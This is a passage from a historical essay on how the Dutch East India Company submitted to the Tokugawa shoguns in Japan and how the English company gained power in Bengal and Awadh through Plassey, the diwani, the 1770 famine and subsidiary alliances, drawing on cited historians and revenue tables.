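The Dutch company opened a trading post at Hirado, in south-western Japan, in 1609. The country's military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, had recently ended decades of civil war and welcomed foreign merchants. Adam Clulow's *The Company and the Shogun* (2014) is the main study of what followed, which its publisher sums up as a change "from aggressive pirates to meek merchants".

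The first quarrel was about rank. The shogun was willing to receive ambassadors from the "King of Holland", as the Dutch called the Prince of Orange for this purpose. But when the company sent Pieter Nuyts in 1627 as the envoy of its own governor-general in Batavia, the Japanese turned him away. Noell Wilson, in a review of Clulow's book, explains that poor translation made things worse. The Dutch letters closed with a polite phrase that in Japanese described a low-ranking servant, which officials took as proof that the governor-general was unimportant.

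Nuyts then became governor of the company's colony on Taiwan, where Japanese merchants also traded. The company tried to tax them, but the shogun's government did not recognize its right to do so. In 1628 Nuyts seized two Japanese ships and their commander. Japan responded by stopping all Dutch trade for four years.

The company gave in and in 1632 handed Nuyts over to the Japanese, who kept him under house arrest until 1636. Van Ittersum (2015), also reviewing *The Company and the Shogun*, points out that the handover contradicted the company's claim to be the legal authority over its own employees. To get Nuyts back, the company gave the shogun an 800-pound brass chandelier, which is still on display at the Tokugawa mausoleum at Nikkō. Its officials had meanwhile begun to call themselves the shogun's "faithful vassals", and travelled each year to his court at Edo, now Tokyo, to pay homage.

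The Japanese expected the Dutch to act like vassals too. When a largely Christian revolt broke out at Shimabara in December 1637, the Dutch supplied gunpowder and cannon and fired more than 400 shots into the rebels' castle. Van Ittersum finds this less strange than it sounds, because the Dutch Republic was a junior partner in Europe as well. For that reason, the city of Amsterdam had lent ships to the king of France in 1628 for his siege of La Rochelle, a stronghold of fellow Protestants.

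### Dejima

The Dutch gained little freedom from their service at Shimabara. In 1640 the shogun's officials told them to pull down their new warehouses at Hirado because the buildings bore a Christian date, and the head of the factory started the demolition at once. The next year they had to move to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. The Japanese had built it to confine the Portuguese, whom they expelled in 1639.

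A guarded bridge joined Dejima to the town, and the Dutch needed permission to cross it. Arriving crews had to hand over their ships' guns and powder until they left. The Dutch could not hold Christian services in public, and they had to replace the head of the trading post every year. For some years a guild of Japanese merchants fixed the price of the raw silk the company sold, much as the company had forced its own prices on the growers of Banda.

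The company accepted all this because Japan had silver. Asian merchants wanted silver more than anything the Dutch could make, and the company constantly struggled to ship enough of it from Europe. In Japan it could sell Chinese silk for silver, spend the silver on cotton cloth in India, and exchange the cloth for spices in the archipelago. After 1639 it was the only European firm that could do so. When Japan stopped the Dutch from exporting silver in 1668, the company switched mainly to copper.

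The company could not have got any of this by force. The mines were inland, behind a large army, and a blockade would have cut off the company's own trade along with everyone else's. At Banda, by contrast, the nutmeg grew on islands so small that a few forts and warships could control the crop. The shogun had hardly any navy, but he could close the market, as he had done for four years after 1628.

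He used that power to limit Dutch violence far from Japan. In 1657 a Dutch ship attacked a Chinese junk off Vietnam. Unlike the Bandanese, the junk's owners had a court they could turn to. They complained in Nagasaki, and Japanese officials ordered the company to pay compensation.

Clulow treats Japan as an example of how Europeans generally had to fit into Asian political orders before about 1800. Noell Wilson is only partly persuaded. She notes that the Dutch got better terms in Persia, Mughal India and Siam, and thinks China is the only close parallel. Chinese forces drove the company out of the Pescadores, islands near Taiwan, in 1624, and out of Taiwan in 1662. She is probably right that Japan was unusually strict. But the company behaved very differently in Nagasaki and on Banda in the same decades, under the same charter and for the same shareholders, so neither its legal powers nor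 its owners' wishes can explain the difference.

### Did the English company begin peacefully?

In an older view, the English company was a trading firm that acquired an empire in the mid-eighteenth century without planning to. The Victorian historian J. R. Seeley wrote that the English had never done anything great "so unintentionally, so accidentally, as the conquest of India". On this account, the French attacks of the 1740s forced the company to raise an army, and the collapse of Mughal power gave it opportunities to use that army.

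Stern argues instead that the company was a government long before then, and his case is strongest for its own settlements. Peers (2012), reviewing Stern's book, mentions that the company gave Madras a mayor and twelve aldermen in 1687 and even decided who in the town could carry an umbrella. That September the directors wrote proudly that the king's charters had put them in "the condition of a Sovereign State in India".

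Jon Wilson puts more emphasis on temperament. He thinks violence was part of the company's structure and culture from the start. It had a monopoly to defend against other Englishmen, and its men lived in small, nervous groups who took minor slights as serious challenges and were afraid of looking weak. In his view, they stayed off Indian territory for so long because Indian states were strong enough to stop them. He doesn't think they had a plan. Dodson (2018), reviewing Wilson's *India Conquered*, quotes him as saying the British empire in India was "never a project or system". Nitin Sinha, another historian in the same round table, asks why we should take British anxiety as genuine and British confidence as a pose, when officials could have found both useful.

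The war of 1686 is strong evidence against the view that the first century was purely peaceful. The directors chose war after long discussion, when they could have paid the duties or left Bengal. The war is much weaker evidence that they meant to rule India. In 1687 they wrote of founding a "large, well-grounded sure English dominion in India for all time to come", and the editor who completed Hunter's book uses the phrase against Seeley. But they wrote it during a war they still hoped to win, and their orders to the fleet were to obtain a port, a mint and a treaty. Six companies of infantry could not have governed Bengal, and the plan did not include taxing it.

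Lenman thinks victory would have led to direct rule anyway, as it did after 1757, when the company's commander also began with more limited aims. That is possible, but the Portuguese had held a fortified port at Goa since 1510 without conquering the country behind it.

Wilson argues that the company kept the peace for most of the century because it was too weak to do anything else. This explains Bengal and Surat well, but it is less convincing for Madras, where the neighbouring rajah was weak and the directors still punished their own man for building a wall. Roe objected to garrisons because they cost more than they earned, an objection that would have held against a weak ruler as well as a strong one. The directors probably meant it when they said that war was against their interest. But their interest depended on what a war would cost and what they could take if they won, and both could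 change. European infantry had effective bayonets from the 1690s and quick-firing field guns by the 1750s, while the Mughal provinces were drifting apart. After the Persian ruler Nader Shah sacked Delhi in 1739, no emperor could send an army to Bengal as Aurangzeb had sent one to Bombay.

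## The English company in Bengal, 1756–1772

By the 1750s the nawabs of Bengal still governed in the emperor's name, but they took no orders from Delhi and kept the office within their own families. The English company held a fort at Calcutta, some land around it and a few inland factories. Between 1757 and 1765 it overthrew three nawabs, beat the emperor's army and obtained the right to tax more than 20 million people.

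### Duty-free trade and its abuse

Roy's *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (2010) counts Bengal as one of the two richest regions of India. Land on the Ganges floodplain could yield up to four times as much as land in the dry interior, so a ruler there could raise more tax per square mile. Europeans came for the cotton cloth and silk. As elsewhere in Asia, the company paid mostly in silver, which made up roughly three quarters of the value of its exports there. The trade grew steadily in the first half of the eighteenth century. Bowen's *The Business of Empire* finds that few people in the company had territorial ambitions.

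The company still paid 3,000 rupees a year in place of customs, as it had in Charnock's time, and in 1717 the emperor Farrukhsiyar had confirmed the arrangement by decree. To claim the exemption, a company official signed a pass, called a *dastak*, which got the goods through the nawab's customs posts. A junior clerk's salary was £5 a year, so the company's men relied on private trade for most of their income. They sent their own goods under company passes and also sold passes to Indian merchants. The merchants paid less for a pass than they would have paid in duty, and the nawab lost the whole duty.

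Siraj ud-Daulah became nawab in April 1756, when he was in his early twenties. The company expected a war with France and was fortifying Calcutta without having asked his permission. He also wanted it to hand over the son of an official he suspected of embezzlement. His messenger entered Calcutta in disguise, and the governor, Roger Drake, refused the letter he carried and threw him out of the town.

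On 1 June Siraj listed his complaints in a letter to a merchant acting as a go-between. The English had built fortifications and dug a ditch "contrary to the established laws of the country". They had given passes to people with no right to them, and they were sheltering subjects whom he wanted to call to account. He would let them stay if they stopped all this and traded on the terms other merchants had accepted under an earlier nawab.

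How the trouble began is fairly clear from the letter, and the complaints about passes and fortifications were true. Yet a company witness later told a parliamentary committee that nobody could give a rational account of its origins, even after questioning Siraj's chief officers. Two senior company men, William Watts and Matthew Collet, blamed their own side, writing home in 1756 that Drake and his council could have settled the matter if they had made any offer at all.

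### The loss and recovery of Calcutta

Siraj marched on Calcutta with tens of thousands of men, and the fort had about 500 defenders. Drake escaped by ship, and the rest surrendered on 20 June. That night the nawab's guards locked their prisoners in a small cell, later known as the Black Hole, where many suffocated. John Holwell, the senior survivor, wrote that 123 out of 146 had died. Some later historians think it was closer to 43 out of 64.

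The company's council at Madras sent a force under Robert Clive, a former clerk who had made his name fighting the French in southern India, and Admiral Charles Watson of the Royal Navy. The council told Clive he could join with anyone in Bengal who was "dissatisfied with the violences of the Nawab's government", so his orders already contained the idea of replacing Siraj when he sailed. He and Watson recovered Calcutta on 2 January 1757. A month later Clive attacked the nawab's camp outside the town in dense fog, and his men lost their way and came under fire from their own guns. History Moments' *defeat of nawab* (2016) gives the English losses as 57 killed and 117 wounded, and the nawab's casualties as 1,300.

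Siraj made peace a few days later. He restored the company's factories and its customs exemption, promised compensation, and conceded the argument about fortifications by allowing it to fortify Calcutta. The company had recovered what it had lost. The Gazette printed the peace terms in London, with a promise by Watson and Clive to "live in a good Understanding with the Nabob" as long as he kept to them.

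### The bargain with Mir Jafar

Britain and France were by then at war, and in March Clive and Watson captured Chandernagore, the French post upriver from Calcutta. The English peace with Siraj lasted only three more months. In a letter to the directors, reprinted as *The Battle of Plassey, 1757*, Clive wrote that they broke it because the nawab was slow to carry out the treaty and was planning to ruin the company with French help. The second fear had some basis, since Siraj was protecting French officers who had escaped from Chandernagore and had invited another French force to come up from the south. He had good reason to look for an ally, because the English had beaten him in February and then attacked a town under his protection.

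Several of the most powerful men at his court also wanted to be rid of him. Mir Jafar, a senior general, wanted to be nawab himself. The Jagat Seths (the title means "banker of the world") were a family of bankers in Murshidabad, the capital. They lent money to the government and handled much of its tax revenue, and Siraj had threatened them.

Historians disagree about who recruited whom for the plot. Marshall's *Bengal* (1988) describes a party of malcontents, led by the Seths, who were ready to use British power for their own ends. Sushil Chaudhury thinks the English did most of the persuading, because French and Armenian competitors had been cutting into their private trade. Both can be partly right, since the plot needed the court's soldiers to stand aside and an outside army to attack. Roy doubts that bankers' support explains much, because Indian rulers borrowed from bankers as the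 company did, and the bankers and the company often distrusted each other.

Mir Jafar signed a secret treaty early in June. He promised the company 10 million rupees, about £1.1 million, for its losses and expenses, and the inhabitants of Calcutta 7.7 million rupees. He promised separate gifts to the army, the navy and the members of the council. The company would receive land south of Calcutta, for which it would pay rent to the nawab, and Mir Jafar would pay for its troops whenever he called on them. Omichund, a merchant who knew of the plot, demanded a share for keeping quiet. Clive showed him a false copy of the treaty that included the payment, on which somebody had forged Watson's signature because Watson would not sign.

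### Plassey

The armies met on 23 June 1757 in a mango grove at Plassey, about a hundred miles north of Calcutta. Clive reported having about 1,000 Europeans, 2,000 sepoys (Indian infantrymen drilled in the European manner) and eight cannon. He estimated the nawab's army at 15,000 cavalry and 35,000 infantry, with more than forty guns.

Clive went into the battle of Plassey far from certain that his allies would keep their word. Mir Jafar had sent him only vague messages. Two days earlier, Clive had asked his officers whether to attack at once or wait. Most wanted to wait, and he voted with them, then changed his mind.

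For several hours the nawab's artillery fired on the grove, where mud banks protected Clive's men. The nawab's gunners withdrew about noon, after a rainstorm had soaked their powder and a cannonball had killed Mir Madan, the best of the loyal commanders. Clive's troops advanced to higher ground, drove back several attempts to bring the guns out again, and stormed the camp. Clive counted 22 dead and 50 wounded on his own side and estimated 500 dead on the other.

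Most of the nawab's soldiers had taken no part. The divisions under Mir Jafar and two other conspirators formed a long curve around Clive's flank and stayed there, while perhaps 12,000 men fought. Clive did not know which troops belonged to the conspirators. In his journal, reprinted in History Moments (2016), he described a large body of cavalry that his guns had "often fired upon to keep at a proper distance" and that later turned out to be Mir Jafar's.

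Roy quotes the Indian historian K. M. Panikkar, who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". That description fits the outcome, because 3,000 men could hardly have beaten 50,000 who all wanted to win. But Mir Jafar seems to have waited to see who was winning, and he might well have sided with Siraj if Clive had lost the artillery duel. Mir Jafar became nawab, and his son had Siraj killed a few days after the battle.

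### What Clive gained and what the company risked

Mir Jafar gave Clive about £234,000. Two years later he gave Clive the rent the company owed for its new land near Calcutta, so the company paid its own employee £27,000 a year. GKToday's *Famine of Bengal 1770* puts the fortune Clive took home in 1760 at £300,000, not counting the yearly rent. When members of Parliament attacked him over the money in 1773, he told them he stood "astonished at my own moderation".

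The company had capital of £3.2 million and was paying a dividend of 6 per cent, or £192,000 a year. Clive's gift was larger than a year's dividend for all the shareholders. To earn £27,000 a year in dividends, he would have needed £450,000 of stock, a seventh of the company.

Clive and the company also faced very different risks. Suppose that defeat would have cost the company £2 million in lost trade, goods and soldiers (an invented but plausible figure), and that victory would bring it £1.1 million. The attack was then worth making for the company only if the chance of winning was better than about 65 per cent, because 2 ÷ (2 + 1.1) is 0.65. Suppose also that Clive, apart from his life, stood to lose a career worth £50,000, another invented figure. With £234,000 to win, he could expect to gain at any chance above about 18 per cent. If the real chance lay between 18 and 65 per cent, attacking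 was in Clive's financial interest but not the company's.

Clive did risk his life, and he may have cared more about the French or his reputation than about money. The calculation also treats all of the £1.1 million as profit, but most of it was compensation for the company's losses in 1756, so the company had even less to gain by fighting.

### Mir Qasim and the war over private trade

Mir Jafar had promised well over £2 million, but the treasury in Murshidabad held about £1.5 million. He fell behind with his payments to the company and could not pay his own troops. In October 1760 the governor of Calcutta, Henry Vansittart, sent soldiers to the palace and made him hand power to his son-in-law, Mir Qasim.

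The new nawab gave the company three districts to pay for its army, and gave Vansittart and his colleagues about £200,000. A House of Commons committee later added up the gifts that accompanied each change of nawab:

| Year | Change of nawab | Private gifts, including shares for the troops |
|---|---|---|
| 1757 | Mir Jafar replaces Siraj ud-Daulah | £1,239,000 |
| 1760 | Mir Qasim replaces Mir Jafar | £200,000 |
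| 1763 | Mir Jafar replaces Mir Qasim | £500,000 |
| 1765 | Mir Jafar's son succeeds him | £139,000 |

Council members decided when to remove a nawab, and they and their officers received most of this money. They received no gifts while Bengal's government was stable, even though stability suited the shareholders.

Mir Qasim was a capable ruler. He paid off much of the debt, moved his capital to Monghyr, a long way upriver from Calcutta, and hired an Armenian general to train his infantry in European methods. But the quarrel over customs had grown much worse since 1756. After Plassey the company's men had moved into the inland trade in salt, tobacco and betel nut, which Bengalis mostly sold to one another. The decree of 1717 was meant to cover only the company's imports and exports, but the Englishmen claimed exemption for this trade too. Their Indian agents, called *gomastas*, used company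 passes and English flags to get past the customs posts.

Warren Hastings, then a junior member of the council, travelled up the Ganges in 1762 and wrote that he did not believe he had passed a boat without an English flag. Mir Qasim complained that the agents took people's goods by force for a quarter of their value and made them pay five rupees for things worth one.

Vansittart agreed with Mir Qasim that English private traders should pay 9 per cent on inland goods, still well below what Indian merchants paid. The rest of the council, except Hastings, rejected the agreement and offered 2.5 per cent, on salt only. Mir Qasim then abolished the duties for everybody, which lost him a good deal of revenue but let his own subjects compete with the English on equal terms. The council insisted that he tax the Indian merchants again. In the council's view, the English had a right to an advantage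 over other traders as well as to an exemption from duty.

William Ellis, the company's chief at Patna and one of Mir Qasim's bitterest opponents, seized the city in June 1763. The nawab's troops retook it, and the council declared war and put Mir Jafar back on the throne. As he retreated, Mir Qasim had the two heads of the Jagat Seth family killed, along with most of his English prisoners. He found refuge with the ruler of Awadh, the province to the west, and with the emperor Shah Alam II. Their combined army, perhaps 40,000 strong, met about 7,000 company troops under Major Hector Munro at Buxar in October 1764. The company won a hard battle in which, unlike at Plassey, no general stood aside.

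This war arose much more directly from a trading dispute than the war of 1757 did, when Clive could cite the French as a reason to fight. The dispute had little to do with the company's own exports. The company's employees refused to pay duty on salt, and its shareholders paid for the year and a half of fighting that resulted.

### How the diwani changed the business

Clive had gone home in 1760 and came back as governor in May 1765. Munro's victory had left the emperor, Shah Alam, in the company's hands and Awadh open to invasion, but Clive thought any further advance would be "extravagantly ambitious and absurd", and he returned Awadh to its ruler for 5 million rupees. On 12 August 1765 Shah Alam granted the company the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and its neighbours Bihar and Orissa, in exchange for 2.6 million rupees a year.

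Formally, the company was only the tax collector, and the nawab remained responsible for defence, order and criminal justice. *Indian Finance*, a history of the company's accounts, describes this arrangement as one state on top of another, with the relationship between them undefined. Marshall says that the nawab's independence was a fiction that the company kept up because it was useful in dealing with other Europeans. The company left the collecting to the nawab's officials, headed by Muhammad Reza Khan, whom the council had chosen as the nawab's deputy.

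In September Clive told the directors that he expected to collect 25 million rupees a year in taxes. Government and the army would cost 6 million in peacetime, the nawab's allowance 4.2 million and the emperor's tribute 2.6 million. That would leave a "clear gain" of 12.2 million rupees, or £1.65 million, a year, more than eight times the company's dividend.

The surplus would buy the company's goods. Before 1757 the directors had bought silver in Europe and shipped it to Calcutta, where their men exchanged it for cloth. After 1765 the company paid weavers with rupees it had collected in tax from Bengali farmers, and shipped the cloth to London. It sent almost no silver to Bengal between 1757 and the 1780s, and even sent some of Bengal's silver to China to buy tea. When the directors heard of the grant, they told their men to increase purchases for the London market as much as they could.

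Before 1757 the company had only a few hundred soldiers and almost no tax revenue in Bengal. This table shows what followed, based on accounts the company gave to the House of Commons in 1773. Net revenue is what remained after the emperor's tribute, the nawab's allowance and the cost of collection.

| Year, May to April | Gross taxes (£ thousand) | Net revenue | Army, administration and building | Left over |
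|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1765–66 | 2,258 | 1,681 | 1,210 | 471 |
| 1766–67 | 3,806 | 2,528 | 1,274 | 1,254 |
| 1767–68 | 3,608 | 2,359 | 1,487 | 872 |
| 1768–69 | 3,787 | 2,402 | 1,573 | 829 |
| 1769–70 | 3,342 | 2,089 | 1,753 | 337 |
| 1770–71 | 3,332 | 2,007 | 1,732 | 275 |

The revenue falls within the range of £2 million to £4 million that Bowen gives for estimates at the time. By 1770 costs were more than double Clive's forecast, with the army the largest item, and the surplus was a sixth of what he had promised. *From Ledger to Budget*, a study of British finance in India, describes the company's book-keeping as advanced for its time but not very reliable as a general balance sheet, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The study also finds that the company's finances deteriorated rapidly within a few years of the diwani.

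A trading company that lost money on a war could stop fighting and go back to buying cloth with silver, but after 1765 the English company paid for its cloth with taxes it could collect only while it had an army in Bengal. Francis Baring, one of its directors, said in 1797 that once the company gave up its military power "there was an end to the Company as sovereigns".

### The famine of 1769–1770

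The rains were poor in 1768 and failed over much of Bengal and Bihar in 1769. The winter rice crop, usually about 70 per cent of the year's supply, was negligible in the worst areas. Rice prices had doubled by the end of 1769, and in 1770 they averaged about six times their 1768 level. Huge numbers of people starved from the spring until the autumn harvest, while smallpox spread among the survivors.

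Estimates of deaths in the Bengal famine of 1770 run from about 1 million to 10 million. The high figure comes from company officials, who thought a third of the population had died, and the Environment & Society Portal still gives it as an upper limit. Rajat Datta, a historian of Bengal's rural economy, thinks about 1.2 million died, or 4 to 5 per cent of the population. The demographer Tim Dyson gives no figure of his own but finds 10 million "barely credible". Nobody had counted the population beforehand, few officials left Calcutta, and many people missing from abandoned villages had moved elsewhere. The lower estimates seem better founded, though all are uncertain.

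The company protected its revenue and was slow to provide famine relief. In January 1770 John Cartier, the new governor, suggested cutting the land tax by about 7 per cent in the worst districts. Ten days later he dropped the idea because the taxes were still coming in. That spring the council raised the tax by 10 per cent, on Reza Khan's advice. It had already bought 120,000 maunds of rice, more than 4,000 tonnes, for the company's soldiers. The company's relief kitchens in Calcutta and Burdwan fed about 3,000 people a day. Some company employees and their agents bought up grain and held it for higher prices, although the council had ordered officials to prevent this.

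Hastings, who became governor in 1772, reported that the revenue had held up only because it was "violently kept up to its former standard". The accounts support him, since gross taxes in 1770–71 were only 12 per cent lower than two years before. How harsh the taxes were depends partly on how many people had died. If a third of the taxpayers had died, the survivors were each paying about a third more. If Datta's estimate is right, the average payment per head fell by about 8 per cent, which was still very heavy for people who had lost most of a harvest.

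Alexander Dow, a former officer in the company's army, wrote in 1772 that its employees thought only of increasing the revenue and had ruined the people by doing so. *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* (Bérubé, 2020) quotes Dow's attack and notes that the company's political opponents soon used it. People in India and Bangladesh remember the Bengal famine as a colonial famine, according to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*. *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, a University of California dissertation, also blames the tax system, which it says damaged the economy during the famine and disrupted relief.

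Other historians put more weight on the weather and on divided government. A ruler would normally have given the landlords a tax holiday and expected them to pass it on to the peasants. The company did not know the landlords and distrusted the nawab's officials, so it was reluctant to grant one.

The company did not cause the drought, and an Indian government might also have failed to feed so many people. But the land tax had already risen by about 30 per cent since the company took over, which must have left many farmers with less grain or money in reserve. The council could have reduced the tax but chose not to. Unlike earlier rulers, it had a commercial reason to keep the tax high, because every rupee it gave up meant less cloth to sell in London.

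### What the directors had ordered

The directors in London had not ordered any of the changes of nawab. News of the fall of Calcutta reached them only in the early summer of 1757, about the time Clive was marching to Plassey. They generally opposed conquest. In 1767 the company's secretary, Robert James, told the House of Commons, "We don't want conquest and power; it is commercial interest only we look for". Bowen shows that people at the company's headquarters said the same for years. He thinks they meant it, because they were trying hard to prevent further wars.

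The directors tried to stop the inland trade as well. In February 1764 they ordered their employees to give it up completely, but the war with Mir Qasim had begun seven months earlier. The shareholders, many of whom had friends or relations in Bengal, soon made them soften the order. In 1765 Clive replaced this unregulated trade with a monopoly of salt, betel nut and tobacco, run for the benefit of the senior employees. He argued that men who could not take gifts needed some other income. The directors condemned the whole business in May 1766 as "the most tyrannic and oppressive conduct that ever was known", but the monopoly lasted until 1768.

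The directors' rule against gifts also failed at first. In 1764 they drew up a contract that forbade employees to accept large presents without permission. Copies reached Calcutta in January 1765, but the council put off signing them. When Mir Jafar died in February, the councillors recognised his son as nawab, collected £139,000 in presents, and left the contracts for Clive to enforce when he arrived.

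Distance explains only part of this. The directors' orders in 1765 arrived in time, but the men meant to carry them out ignored them because obeying would have cost them a fortune. The directors could dismiss a man, but he might be rich enough to retire by the time the letter reached Bengal. Some of those who came home bought company stock and voted in its elections. In 1763 Clive spent about £100,000 on shares and divided them among his friends to create extra votes against the directors who were threatening his £27,000 a year. He lost that election, but his allies won control the next year and sent him back to Bengal.

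The shareholders' interests also changed. Clive realised before anybody in London that the company was about to become much richer, and in April 1765 he wrote home telling his agents to put all his money into its stock. When the news arrived a year later, the share price rose sharply, and the shareholders voted to raise the dividend from 6 to 10 per cent, then to 12.5. They had not asked for an empire, but they now received its taxes as dividends, which made it hard for the directors to give Bengal back. Rising costs there helped cause the financial crisis of 1772.

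In 1769 the directors sent out three supervisors, including Vansittart, with authority over every official in India. Their ship, the *Aurora*, left the Cape of Good Hope in December and disappeared. In August 1771 the directors decided that the nawab's officials were keeping too much of the tax money, and told the council to "stand forth as Duan" and collect the taxes with the company's own men. Hastings carried out the order in 1772 and moved the treasury to Calcutta.

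## How hired troops became territory in India, 1746–1856

Outside Bengal, the English company gained much of its Indian territory by hiring out soldiers. A ruler who wanted protection agreed to pay for company troops, fell behind on the payments, and gave up land to settle the debt. The French company had developed an early form of this method in south India about fifteen years before the English received the diwani.

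### Dupleix rents out an army

In 1746, when Britain and France were at war, the French company captured Madras. The nawab of the Carnatic, the coastal country around Madras, sent his son with about 10,000 men to take the town. On 24 October a French officer, Louis Paradis, met this army at the river Adyar with 350 Frenchmen and 700 sepoys. His men waded across, fired in volleys and charged. The nawab's army lost about 300 men and fled, while the French side lost two sepoys.

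Drilled infantry could by then reload quickly and hold off cavalry with bayonets, as the English company's men in Bengal in 1686 could not.

Joseph François Dupleix, the French governor at Pondicherry, realised that Indian rulers would pay for soldiers like these. He lent 400 Frenchmen to claimants in two succession disputes. Chanda Sahib wanted to be nawab of the Carnatic, and Muzaffar Jang wanted to be nizam, or ruler, of Hyderabad, the large Mughal province inland. In August 1749 their combined army killed the old nawab at Ambur, and Chanda Sahib took his place. French troops went on to Hyderabad, and in 1753 a later nizam handed over the taxes of four coastal districts to pay them.

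Roe had objected that garrisons cost more than they earned, but Dupleix had found somebody else to pay for them.

The English in Madras backed the dead nawab's son, Muhammad Ali. In 1751 Robert Clive seized Arcot, the Carnatic's capital, with 200 British soldiers and 300 sepoys, and held it for seven weeks against several thousand men. Muhammad Ali became nawab, and the French recalled Dupleix in 1754.

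In 1749, before Ambur, the Madras council sent troops to restore a deposed raja of Tanjore, a small kingdom to the south, in return for a port. It abandoned him when the sitting raja offered the same port. This looks much more like business than self-defence, though *The Indian States*, a British survey of 1922, held that French rivalry had forced Madras into the princes' quarrels "in sheer self-defence". That is a fair description of the years after Ambur.

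### The sepoy regiments

The company raised its first regular sepoy battalions at Madras. Welsch (2022) shows in *The Company's Sword* that it drew largely on Indian sources to form them. Indian officers' ranks, such as *subedar* and *jemadar*, took their names from armies already in the region, and soldiers moved back and forth between serving the company and serving local rulers.

Some of these soldiers had ambitions of their own. Yusuf Khan, who commanded company sepoys in the far south, tried to make himself ruler of Madurai. The company and Muhammad Ali joined forces against him and hanged him in 1764.

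The Bengal regiments recruited mainly in Awadh and around Benares. According to Welsch, the nawabs of Awadh had built up a supply of peasant soldiers there to depend less on Delhi, and the company took over that supply. Awadh later lost much of its revenue to the company as well.

### How a subsidiary alliance worked

The company's agreements with Indian rulers gradually settled into a standard form, the subsidiary alliance. The ruler accepted company troops in or near his lands and paid for them in cash or territory. He dealt with other states only through the company, dismissed any other Europeans in his service, and received a company envoy, called a Resident, at his court. In February 1801 the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, told his Resident at Hyderabad that the purpose was to make the Indian states too dependent on the British to combine against them, according to the online article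 *Subsidiary alliance*.

Most rulers first hired company troops for a single war. The troops then stayed, and the ruler was paying for two armies. His own was less effective, so he neglected or disbanded it. After that he could hardly refuse when the company sent more troops or charged more for them, and he often needed its soldiers to force his own landlords to pay their taxes.

The ruler owed the company a fixed cash subsidy for its troops, but his revenue depended on the harvest. In a bad year he fell into arrears and borrowed, sometimes from the company's own employees, and the interest made the next year's payments harder to meet. Eventually the company offered to take land instead of cash. If the land covered only his old debts, he still owed the next subsidy and had less territory to tax for it.

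The company decided how many troops the ruler needed and charged him for them. Because its soldiers were already in his country, it could use force if he refused to pay.

### Awadh, 1765–1856

Awadh went through all of this. The company had restored it to its nawab, Shuja-ud-Daula, after defeating him at Buxar. These were the main payments that he and his successors agreed to:

| Year | Payment |
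|---|---|
| 1765 | 5 million rupees, once |
| 1773 | 210,000 rupees a month for a company brigade while he used it |
| 1775 | 260,000 rupees a month, plus Benares and nearby districts worth 2.3 million a year |
| 1787 | 5 million rupees a year |
| 1797 | Up to 550,000 rupees a year more |
| 1798 | 7.6 million rupees a year, plus the fort of Allahabad |
| 1801 | About half of Awadh, in place of the subsidy |
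| 1856 | The rest of Awadh |

In 1774 Shuja-ud-Daula hired a brigade from the company to help him conquer his neighbours, the Rohillas, and he probably thought it was a bargain. The brigade cost him about 2.5 million rupees a year, and he promised the company another 4 million for the conquest. Basu (1943), in *Oudh and the East India Company, 1785-1801*, cites a chronicler who says Shuja's conquests raised his revenue from 11.5 million rupees a year to 17 million. If that is right, the new land would have covered both costs in little more than a year.

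Shuja-ud-Daula, the nawab of Awadh, died in January 1775. His son, Asaf-ud-Daula, gave up Benares that year and left the government to his ministers, one of whom disbanded much of the father's army. Tax collectors kept money meant for troops they did not maintain. By 1792, Basu finds, people regarded the nawab's army as useless, apart from the men under one capable commander. When the Rohillas fought again in 1794, only the company's troops fought them.

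The nawab still paid for both armies. In 1782–83 an English accountant at Lucknow, the nawab's capital, counted 61,867 infantry and cavalry in the nawab's service, at a cost of 7.5 million rupees, or about 120 rupees a man. In October 1797 the company had 10,741 soldiers in Awadh, who cost the nawab up to 5.55 million rupees, or about 520 rupees a man. Many of the nawab's soldiers existed only on paper, while the company's were real, so the gap in cost per actual soldier was smaller. But part of the company's charge was also for absent men, because in 1797 the governor-general, Sir John Shore, persuaded Asaf to pay for two more regiments and no new troops came to Awadh.

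Basu prints an account of expected income and spending for 1796–97, which shows how little room there was:

| Awadh, 1796–97 | Million rupees |
|---|---|
| Gross revenue | 23.8 |
| The nawab's private expenses | 7.4 |
| The nawab's own army | 6.3 |
| Company subsidy, pensions and wages | 10.0 |
| Arrears from the year before | 3.7 |
| Deficit, after a gain on exchanging coins | 3.2 |

The account leaves out interest on his loans. Without the arrears, the year would have ended with a tiny surplus.

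The subsidy's share of Awadh's revenue depends on what counts as revenue. Roy estimates that the subsidy took about 74 per cent between 1784 and 1792. But in 1783 the Resident put the nawab's net revenue at 14.5 million rupees, and a subsidy of 5 million is only about a third of that. Roy's revenue figure is less than half the Resident's, possibly because it covers only the cash that reached the treasury. The Resident said that the nawab never collected the full amount.

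Basu blames the collapse on despotic government, in which the people had no share. The accounts partly support this, since Asaf spent more on himself than on the company's troops. He kept 1,200 elephants and 3,000 saddle horses that he never rode. But a nawab with a useless army and an unpaid bill would ordinarily have faced a rebellion or an invasion, and the company's troops protected him from both. In 1834 the company's directors admitted that their connection with Awadh had sheltered tyranny and made resistance to it hopeless.

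After Asaf died in 1797, Shore recognised one heir, deposed him, and installed Asaf's half-brother, Sa'adat Ali. In February 1798 Sa'adat Ali signed a new treaty that raised the subsidy to 7.6 million rupees. The company promised to keep at least 10,000 men in Awadh, and the nawab promised to pay for any above 13,000 if it "should become necessary" to send them.

The treaty did not make clear who would decide whether more company troops were necessary, and Wellesley, who arrived a few months later, decided that they were. He warned of an Afghan invasion and told Sa'adat to disband his own troops and take more of the company's, which would add nearly £500,000 a year to the subsidy he paid. Sa'adat offered to abdicate, then withdrew the offer. He also said he could not pay, so Wellesley demanded land. In November 1801 Sa'adat gave up districts that yielded about £1.5 million a year, which was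 more than the old subsidy and the increase together. By the 1850s they yielded nearly twice as much, and the company kept the difference.

Sa'adat's successors owed no subsidy on the half they kept. They supplied the company with grain and animals in its wars, and lent it £2 million for campaigns, including one against Nepal. In return the company gave the nawab the title of king and a strip of unhealthy forest that it valued at half the loan. But the treaty of 1801 obliged them to govern well and follow the company's advice, and governors-general complained for fifty years that they did neither.

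In the 1830s the company's Resident in Awadh, John Low, suggested replacing the king with his heir and taking no money or land in return. He thought Indians would otherwise never believe the company had acted for the good of the people. In February 1856 the company deposed the last king and took the whole country, citing misgovernment. It had cited an unpaid bill in 1801, but this king was an ally who owed it nothing.

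### The Carnatic and Hyderabad

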